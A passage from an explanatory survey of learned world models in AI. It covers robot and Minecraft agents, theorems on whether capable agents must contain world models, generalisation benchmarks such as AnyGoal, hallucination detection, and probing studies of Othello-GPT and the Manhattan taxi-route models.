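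The model's predictions did not have to be exact. In one reaching task, the action that V-JEPA 2-AC rated best pointed in the right direction but covered only about half the correct distance. Since the system took a new image after every action, it could cover the remaining distance in later steps. In all three reaching tasks reported in detail, the gripper ended less than 4 centimetres from its target.

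### Learning Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Unlike DreamerV3, which learned by playing, Dreamer 4 learned offline from recordings of people's play. It used 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned offline.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), since updated to cover Dreamer 4, describes how the system was trained. The developers first trained a world model on 2,500 hours of video with the players' keyboard and mouse actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the players, and finally let it practise inside the world model, using learned reward functions to score its progress. The world model generates video in a compressed form that a decoder can turn back into pixels, so Dreamer 4 combines features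 of pixel models and latent models.

Dreamer 4's developers also compared it with versions that only imitated the recorded players. Practice inside the model made the policy more successful and faster. Even without this practice, imitation worked better when it used the world model's internal representations than when it started from scratch or from Google's language model Gemma 3. These comparisons are more direct evidence for the value of a world model than the comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo, because the versions of Dreamer 4 had more in common.

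The agent faced new terrain in every episode because Minecraft generates a new world each time, but the same program generated the worlds in the recordings, and the rules of the game did not change. Dreamer 4 therefore shows that a model can replace practice within one game, but it is weaker evidence about transfer to a different environment. Being the first to obtain diamonds also means only that the agent sometimes succeeded.

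### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Many successful agents have no component that anyone built as a world model. Two theorems nevertheless suggest that agents with certain abilities must have learned one. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent does not need an internal model, because it can observe the world and react.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate *causal* model of its environment. Such a model covers the effects of interventions as well as correlations. For example, a falling barometer usually means rain, so an agent can use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella. But if someone turns the needle by hand, the agent should ignore the reading. An agent that decides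 correctly in both cases has learned that moving the needle doesn't cause rain, which can't be inferred from the correlation alone.

The proof requires the agent to make good decisions across a very wide range of interventions, and it lets the agent adapt its policy to each one. It does not explain how the agent would detect a shift. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the other variables that determine the outcome. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition because it does not affect the weather, but moving a robot arm usually violates it.

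Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities must not change over time. The agent must handle goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

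√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, and we want to know how often the command "forward" works. We give the robot a goal it can meet either by moving forward at most k times in 100 attempts or by moving forward more than k times. Its first action shows which option it has chosen. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 70, the command works about 70 per cent of the time. We can therefore estimate this rate from the robot's choices, even if nobody can find it in the robot's network.

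If P is one half, n is 101 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the limit rises only to 0.10. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have a fairly accurate model. The result is weaker for rare events, which are often the ones that matter in a new situation. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent's estimate can be wrong by 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

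The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that has memorised a route to one goal, like the first agent in the grid, because it is not competent at a range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that do not see the whole state.

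Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well across many shifts or goals, and show that it must have learned a model. Neither guarantees that the agent will do well in a new environment. The 2025 theorem also covers only a single environment whose rules stay fixed, so an agent that has mastered a simulator must contain a model of that simulator, including any features that differ from the real world.

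### When does training recover the true state?

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) starts from the training method rather than the finished agent. LeJEPA, the method behind LeWorldModel's penalty, trains an encoder to give similar representations to two related observations, such as nearby video frames, while keeping the representations Gaussian. The paper examines when this training recovers the variables that describe the world, such as the angles of a robot's joints.

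The proof assumes that these variables are independent of each other and that their distribution stays the same over time. Each variable's next value must depend only on its current value plus random noise. If the variables are also Gaussian and follow

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

with ρ between 0 and 1, then an encoder that fully minimises the loss recovers them exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. Among all worlds that satisfy the other assumptions, only those with Gaussian variables have this guarantee.

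Any distortion makes the representation less stable over time. If ρ is 0.9, an undistorted variable has a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, a suitably scaled quadratic version has 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic version has 0.9³ = 0.73. Training favours representations that change little between related observations, so it selects the undistorted one.

A rotated state is as good as the original for many kinds of planning, because rotation does not change distances. A planner that minimises distance to the goal will choose the same actions with either state. If the encoder bends or stretches the state, a path that is straight in the encoded space may be a detour in reality.

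Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated arm with two joints. A linear formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the learned representation when they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50 per cent when they used recordings of an agent pursuing goals. Such an agent spends most of its time in a few positions, and its two joints change at different rates. The recordings broke several of the theory's assumptions at once, so it is unclear which violation caused the drop. The researchers recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk.

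Planning can still work without this guarantee. LeWorldModel was trained on the same kind of goal-directed recordings of this arm and planned better than PLDM and DINO-WM. But its tests used start and goal states from those recordings, where a distorted state may be good enough.

The guarantee covers only the state. A planner also needs to know how actions change that state, which Klindt and colleagues leave to future work. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) studies when training a JEPA on actions is enough for it to learn causal mechanisms.

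## Do learned world models hold outside their training data?

World models usually learn from recordings of someone pursuing a goal, and an expert with a goal tends to take the same action in the same situation. Nam and colleagues show that this is a problem because a model can then predict the next state from the situation alone, without using the action.

Suppose an agent moves left or right along a row of numbered squares, and the expert always steps towards a block. With the agent on square 5 and the block on square 2, the expert steps left and lands on square 4. Two rules fit every recording of this kind:

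- The agent moves one square in the direction of the action.
- The agent moves one square towards the block, whatever the action.

Now a planner uses each rule to predict where the agent would land if it stepped right from square 5. The first rule correctly gives square 6, and the second gives square 4. Under the second rule, every plan leads to the same place, so the planner has no basis for choosing one plan over another.

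In general, let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(a | s) the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. Across the expert's recordings, the next state then has the probability

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

A model that has learned T^π ignores the action and predicts what usually happens to the expert. If the state completely determines the expert's action, the sum has only one term, and the model makes no errors on the training data or on held-out recordings of the same expert. An ordinary test therefore cannot reveal the problem. A test has to include familiar actions in situations where the expert would not have taken them. If two such actions in the same situation lead to different states, a model that predicts the same result for both must be wrong about at least one.

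Push-T, the block-pushing task, has this weakness because the expert nearly always moves towards the block when it is far away. Nam and colleagues therefore made a second task, Avoid-T, with the same agent, block and rules of motion. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block.

Nam and colleagues also measured how much LeWorldModel's internal predictions changed when they swapped the recorded action for each of nine others. The predictions changed less in situations where the goal left the expert little choice. The model still used the action, but it seems to have relied partly on the expert's habits. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity does not prove that the predictions were wrong.

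### Eight new tasks with familiar parts

AnyGoal contains eight new tasks based on four standard ones. Each model trains only on the original task.

| Original task | New tasks with free movement | New tasks with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | – |
| Push-T: push a block onto a target | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: put the block on the target upside down. Anti-goal: push it away from the target |
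| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and put it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

Nam and colleagues checked that every position, angle and action in the new tasks was familiar on its own. At least 99 per cent of the values had to fall within the training range, and at least 95 per cent had to be no more unusual than the most extreme 1 per cent of the training data on each of two measures. All eight tasks passed. The researchers separately checked the complete combinations of state and action to estimate how much of each new task was rare in training.

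The researchers tested five world models. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, described in the previous section, predict representations. So does the Sensorimotor World Model, which also learns to infer the action from two successive states. DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. The researchers also trained predictors that received the true state, such as the positions and angles of objects, instead of an image. The last column of the table shows one of these, which has the same design as LeWorldModel's predictor. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a planner using each model reached its goal.

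| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 |
| Anti-goal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 |
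| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 |

LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85 per cent on Push-T to 27 per cent on Avoid-T, and DINO-WM's fell from 74 to 11 per cent. IRASim's score of zero on Avoid-T is little evidence of poor generalisation, since it rarely succeeded on Push-T either.

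Much of the trouble must come from how the models represent images, because ignoring the action cannot fully explain these failures. The predictor given the true state learned from the same recordings and succeeded on Avoid-T every time, so the recordings contained enough information about free movement. A new combination of familiar positions can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the encoder may represent it incorrectly.

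The Sensorimotor World Model did as well on all four free-movement tasks as on the originals. It shares LeWorldModel's basic design, but an extra training task forces its representation to keep information about what each action did. That may be why its performance did not drop on Avoid-T, although it also uses one past image instead of three. Its success rate still fell on tasks involving contact, from 85 to 32 per cent on Stack-T and from 70 to 24 per cent on Extract-Peg.

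### Why contact is harder

Even access to the true state did not keep predictions accurate once the agent had to touch something. The one-step error of the true-state predictor in the table rose to 52 times its original level on Anti-goal, 54 times on Extract-Peg, 476 times on Stack-T and 940 times on Cube-Diagonal. A second true-state predictor had increases ranging from 13 to 1,026 times. These are squared errors, so a 476-fold rise means a typical prediction was about 22 times further from the truth. The rises also look large because the original errors were tiny. A third true-state predictor showed no increase on Cube-Diagonal, but its error on the original Cube task was already about a thousand times larger than the others'.

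Prediction error increased less for the five image-based models on the contact tasks, by up to eight times for one step. These ratios cannot be compared with those of the true-state predictors, because each model's error is measured in its own prediction space.

Free movement is easier because the effect of an action is nearly the same everywhere. The next state is roughly

next state = f(current state) + g(action)

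A model that has learned g in one part of the space can use it in another, but this fails when the agent touches objects. A step to the right moves a T-shaped block only if the agent is touching its left side, and whether the block slides or turns depends on where the agent touches it. Experience of stepping right in open space or pushing the block from other sides does not help the model predict this motion. Nam and colleagues note that generalisation may still be possible, but only with further assumptions about how objects interact.

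### Better prediction without better planning

On TR-Route, DriftWorld's prediction error was about a hundredth of its error on the original task, yet its planning success fell from 90 to 73 per cent. By contrast, the Sensorimotor World Model's error rose 84-fold on Cube-Hop, while its success stayed at about 75 per cent.

One reason is that a planner needs only one sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In open space many sequences do, so a rough model may be good enough. When the task involves contact, few sequences work, and the two measures agree more closely.

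Planning can also fail despite good predictions because the planner compares them with the goal in the model's own space, where distances may be distorted, as the previous section explained. For image generators, the planner compares pixels, and a low average error can hide a small but decisive difference, such as the agent's position. Both image generators predicted the next image better on Avoid-T than on Push-T, but neither ever completed Avoid-T.

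The test may also be harder than some real uses. The planner carried out all 25 steps of a plan before it made a new observation, so it could not correct an early mistake. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot system in the previous section, took a new image after every action.

### Video models and the laws of motion

AnyGoal's tasks all recombine familiar values. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) also tested values that were absent from training. They simulated simple two-dimensional scenes in which objects moved and collided according to classical mechanics, then trained video generators to continue each scene from its first frames.

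The generators followed the laws almost perfectly within the training range. They made more mistakes on new combinations of familiar objects, but improved as the researchers scaled up training. They failed on unseen values, such as speeds outside the training range, and larger models and more data did not fix this.

The errors suggest that the generators had not learned the laws. They tended to imitate the most similar training example, where similarity depended most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape. For example, after training on balls of one colour and squares of another, a generator given a ball in the squares' colour could turn it into a square.

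These were small models from 2024, trained on artificial data. Later models produce far more convincing video, but the survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025, revised 2026) still finds a clear gap between how fluent their videos look and how well they obey physics. According to the survey, models capture the dynamics that particular benchmarks test but aren't consistently strong across benchmarks.

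### Detecting false predictions

A convincing video of something impossible is a particular danger for an agent that plans with it. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call such output hallucination and argue that it comes mainly from gaps in the training data. They collected 427 hours of recordings from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and arcade games. They then trained a model with 350 million parameters, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks. It hallucinated in three ways:

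- *The picture is wrong from the start.* The encoder and decoder cannot reproduce an unfamiliar scene and replace it with a familiar one. For example, a new maze comes out with the walls of a maze from training.
- *The model ignores the action.* This is the failure that AnyGoal was built to expose.
- *The scene drifts into the impossible.* In the game Pong, for instance, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

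To detect the second kind, the researchers shuffled the actions between examples and divided the resulting error by the error with the correct actions. The ratio is close to 1 if the model ignores the action. It averaged 1.12 on tasks absent from training, just above Hansen and Wang's threshold of 1.1, below which they count the action as ignored.

They also found three warning signals that need no correct answers. The first takes a predicted state ẑ, turns it into an image and encodes that image again:

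u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A prediction that matches a familiar scene should come back almost unchanged, while a faulty one tends to change. The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the second signal measures how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps. The third compares predictions that start from different random noise. Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion.

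On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal correlated at about −0.8 with prediction quality. The signals also identified tasks on which the model ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.92 to 0.94 for impossible scenes, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, so for that kind of failure the signals add little to measuring motion.

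Hansen and Wang first tried to reduce hallucination without new data. Long arcade games dominated their recordings, so they continued training and gave each task equal weight. This improved predictions on the 200 training tasks, but predictions on the ten unseen tasks remained far worse than repeating the last image.

They then collected 50 short recordings for each unseen task and continued training. One method used the first warning signal to choose the plan whose predicted outcome looked least reliable, then carried it out. The table compares this with other ways of collecting data. The middle column gives the improvement in decibels (dB) over repeating the last image. A rise of 3 dB halves the squared error. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that acts at random scores 0.12.

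| Source of the new recordings | Prediction (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Agent that does nothing | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| People playing freely | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All five together | +4.0 | 0.39 |

The warning signal led to a planning score almost as high as the one from an expert's recordings. Random actions and inaction lowered the score, even though both made the predictions far more accurate. The planning scores are rough because they average only three attempts per task.

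The errors were "preventable" only in a limited sense, because the researchers removed them by training on the new tasks, which made those tasks part of the training data. Hansen and Wang also say it is still open whether the results hold for much larger models or real robots.

General-purpose image encoders trained on much larger datasets can also remedy the first kind of hallucination. Four such encoders reproduced images from the unseen tasks about as well as those from the training tasks. Hansen and Wang's own encoder did better than all four on the training tasks, but its squared error was roughly a hundred times larger on the unseen tasks than on the training tasks.

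### Text games in new layouts

Results seem more encouraging for language models that simulate text games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's GPT-4o playing several such games, then trained two open language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the game's response to each command. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, over 99 per cent of the simulated responses matched the real ones word for word.

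Li and colleagues then tested the simulators on new ALFWorld layouts. One test rearranged familiar types of room, while the other used new room types or layouts. In both tests, agents succeeded about as often in the simulated game as in the real one. The researchers conclude that the simulators had learned how the game works instead of memorising particular rooms.

However, these layouts are not very far from the training data. The commands and rules stayed the same, and opening a drawer has the same effect in any room. The simulator also received a full description of the starting state, including things the player could not yet see, such as the contents of closed drawers, so it only had to apply the same rules to a new list of objects.

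The simulators did worse when they lacked such information. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, the simulator had to invent the search results. Li and colleagues took the actions that agents chose in the simulator, replayed them in the real environment and divided the resulting success rate by the agents' normal success rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. For GPT-4o in WebShop, it was 0.56, but it rose to almost 1 when the simulation started from real search results.

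The simulators were also less reliable with unfamiliar players. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, took actions that GPT-4o rarely would, which led the simulation away from its training data. In SciWorld, a game of science experiments, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 when the simulator was trained only on GPT-4o's games. It rose to 0.81 when the simulator was trained on the same number of games from four different players, though that figure is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini won only 13 per cent of its real games. The average ratio for the four players absent from training rose from 0.83 to 0.91, though it fell for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

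### Wider coverage and caution

The most direct way to stop a model from ignoring actions is to record more varied ones. Suppose the expert in the row of squares steps away from the block 5 per cent of the time. From square 5, the agent then lands on square 4 in 95 per cent of cases and on square 6 in the rest. If a model ignores the action, its best prediction is 4.1, with an average squared error of 0.19. A model that uses the action has no error, so training now favours it.

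Two results support this remedy. Mixing players improved performance in SciWorld, and recordings of people playing freely raised Hansen and Wang's shuffling ratio on the unseen tasks to 2.4. But Nam and colleagues doubt that coverage can be complete in a complicated environment. Often nobody knows which states are reachable, and a team that has only old recordings cannot fill the gaps.

A more cautious approach is to keep the agent away from the gaps. Some planning methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

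score of a plan = predicted result − κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how cautious the agent is. This makes an agent less likely to choose a plan because of a prediction error in its favour. But it also holds the agent close to what the expert did, which would be a handicap in Avoid-T, where success requires moves that the expert seldom made.

*MEND* (2026) tries to repair doubtful predictions. It divides the predicted state into patches of the scene and uses a detector to find those that look wrong. It then either moves these patches towards states it classifies as valid, leaving the rest unchanged, or saves the case for later training. Repairing only some patches makes sense if, as the paper reports, hallucination starts locally and becomes more concentrated as it grows. However, a prediction can look entirely plausible and still show the result of a different action from the one taken.

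An agent can also use its model to check an action it cannot undo before taking it. In WebShop, Li and colleagues had agents simulate a purchase and go ahead only if the simulation predicted success. Every agent they tested did better with this check. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18 to 33 per cent with up to two checks, but only to 26 per cent with up to fifty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour, so the simulator's predictions match the real shop less well.

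### Mechanisms that depend on few variables

Nam and colleagues also describe a condition under which a model would not need to see every combination. Suppose each part of the next state depends on only a few variables:

next value of variable k = Tₖ,ᵣ(uₖ)

Here uₖ is the short list of variables that affect variable k, including any relevant parts of the action. The letter r stands for the *regime*, such as free movement, contact or grasping, because different rules may apply in each. The full combination of state and action may then be new, as long as every uₖ in the new task also occurred in training under the same regime. If the learned rule for variable k is wrong by at most εₖ on familiar inputs, the total error is at most

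√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

where K is the number of variables. With ten variables and an error of at most 0.01 in each, the prediction as a whole is wrong by at most 0.032.

A model needs far less data when each variable depends on only a few others. If there are ten variables with ten possible values each, and the next value of each depends on only three of them, the model has 10 × 10³ = 10,000 cases to learn in a given regime instead of ten billion.

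In the row of squares, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and the action. Recordings of a step right from square 5 with the block on square 8 are therefore enough to predict the same step with the block on square 2, which the recordings may never show. The same reasoning probably explains why the true-state predictors did so well on Avoid-T, since the recordings, taken across many block positions, showed the agent moving in every direction from most places. It also fits the text games, where the result of opening a drawer depends only on that drawer.

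One of the condition's two demanding requirements is that training must find the right rules. Recordings with the block in many places still fit the rule that the agent always moves towards it, so covering every short list of variables does not by itself rule out a model that ignores actions. Nam and colleagues assume in their proof that this problem does not arise, and they leave open how to solve it.

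The other condition is that the short lists must be familiar from training, and they often aren't when objects touch. In Cube-Diagonal, every position and angle of the gripper had occurred in training, and so had every position and angle of the cube. But the result of a grasp depends on the angle between the two, and the recordings showed the gripper closing on flat faces, never on opposite edges.

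## Does a system that predicts well contain a model of the world?

Engineers built the systems in the previous section as world models. They train a language model or other sequence predictor only to continue a list of symbols, but it might still form an implicit world model.

Accurate prediction does not prove that a system contains a model of the world. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler accurately predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits, without knowing why planets move that way. Newton's laws give the same orbits and also explain the tides and the path of a cannonball. Researchers who want to know whether a network has only fitted a pattern, as Kepler did, or has learned something like Newton's laws therefore have to examine more than the accuracy of its predictions.

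### A board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. They gave it neither the rules nor the board, and represented each of the 60 playable squares only as a word in its vocabulary. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move in new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

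Memorisation cannot explain this. Othello has four possible first moves. The researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. The missing games were outside the support of the training distribution, although they followed the same rules and could reach some of the same boards by other routes.

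The researchers then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. They used a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to predict the content of each square from these numbers. A probe with one hidden layer got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network depended on what that network had learned. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 per cent wrong even on the trained network.

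In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Earlier linear probes for black and white reached only 75 per cent, because the colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn and a weighted sum cannot reverse its answer to match.

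A probe might recover the board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information to predict moves. Li and colleagues tested this by altering the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unaltered. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.

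The network does not seem to rely on its representation of the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both methods.

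The finding extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled boards.

### A false map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and generated directions between them, such as "north, north, east". One training set had the shortest routes, another had the shortest routes after they randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third had random drives. They trained transformers to predict the next direction from these sequences alone.

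The transformers did well on ordinary tests. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Linear probes could identify the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

A system can pass a test of whether its next move is legal without knowing anything about the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two very different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so testing only the next move does not show whether the system can tell them apart.

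The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations (*compression*), while routes to different states should allow different ones (*distinction*). The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives scores for compression and distinction (recall), and the percentage of valid routes for different probabilities of a detour at each step.

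| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random drives | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 directions, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, about a third of them would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make the model fail.

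Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by a model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be followed on real ones. Some streets on the resulting map ran east despite being labelled north-west, and others would have needed flyovers. A map drawn the same way from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. Random errors in following a correct map therefore don't fully explain the model's mistakes.

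However, this map came from the model trained on random drives, which coped well with detours. A system can apparently have an incoherent map and still find its way in most situations. The models trained on shortest routes were fragile, probably for the same reason as the world models that learned from an expert's recordings. Their training data contained no wrong turns, so they had no examples of how to recover from one.

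The results for Othello were similar. The Othello-GPT trained on random legal games did well on compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly even when the researchers replaced its chosen moves with others. A version trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as the researchers replaced its moves. The best evidence for an internal model of the board therefore comes from a network whose training games covered the possibilities unusually well.

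### The inductive bias probe

Foundation models, which engineers train on large amounts of data and then adapt to many uses, need to do more than their original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore test how such a model learns something new. Every learner needs an inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, and a model that has learned the state of the world should be biased towards rules that depend on that state. The test, called an *inductive bias probe*, works as follows:

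1. Postulate a state φ(x) for every input x. In Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the board they lead to.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small data set D of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on D, which means continuing its training on these examples, and record its predictions m_D(x) for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many new sets of random labels.
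5. Measure how often pairs of inputs get the same prediction.

The first score measures whether the model respects the state:

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over data sets and pairs of inputs. The second score measures whether the model distinguishes states:

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ) ]

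Suppose an agent starts on square 1 of a row and can step right, step left or stay. Take four inputs:

- A: right (ends on square 2)
- B: right, right, left (ends on square 2)
- C: right, right (ends on square 3)
- D: right, right, right, left (ends on square 3)

The model is fine-tuned on two other sequences, one that reaches square 2 with a step right and one that reaches square 3 with a step left. Whatever their labels, both examples fit a rule that assigns labels by square and a rule that assigns them by last move. The table shows what each rule predicts for A, B, C and D.

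| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | Rule based on the square | Rule based on the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

A and B share a square, as do C and D. With the rule based on the square, predictions within each of these pairs always agree, so R-IB is 1. Predictions for the four pairs with different squares agree half the time, so D-IB is 0.5. A correct model can't average higher than that, because random labels for two states are equal half the time. With the rule based on the last move, R-IB falls to 0.5 and D-IB to 0.25. Both scores are necessary because a model that always predicts 0 would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.

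### Rows of squares and Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe with 100 data sets of 100 examples each and rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares networks that started from random weights with networks that had first learned to predict the next move. The LSTM is an older design that updates a memory after each symbol.

| Network | Five squares, R-IB | Five squares, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
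|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both trained networks predicted legal moves every time on the row of squares and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet neither consistently relied on the square or the board when given a new task. On the row, scores were high with two squares and fell as the researchers added more. In Othello, training on moves did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

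The researchers suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal next moves, since that is all the original task requires at each step. To test this, they split pairs of different boards by whether their legal next moves matched. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The other four designs they tested showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned networks to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but still implied the correct legal moves.

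The Othello scores need cautious interpretation, because a network could represent the board exactly and still get a low D-IB. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by only one disc have unrelated labels, and a network that tended to give similar boards similar labels would score low.

The scores also do not match performance on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to identify which colour had more discs, the one trained on moves reached 96 per cent accuracy and the one that started from random weights only 75 per cent. They conclude that networks with better scores adapt better to such tasks, but they publish the correlations without a plus or minus sign. When calculated from the published tables for all ten networks, the correlations with accuracy are negative, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse.

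### False laws of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

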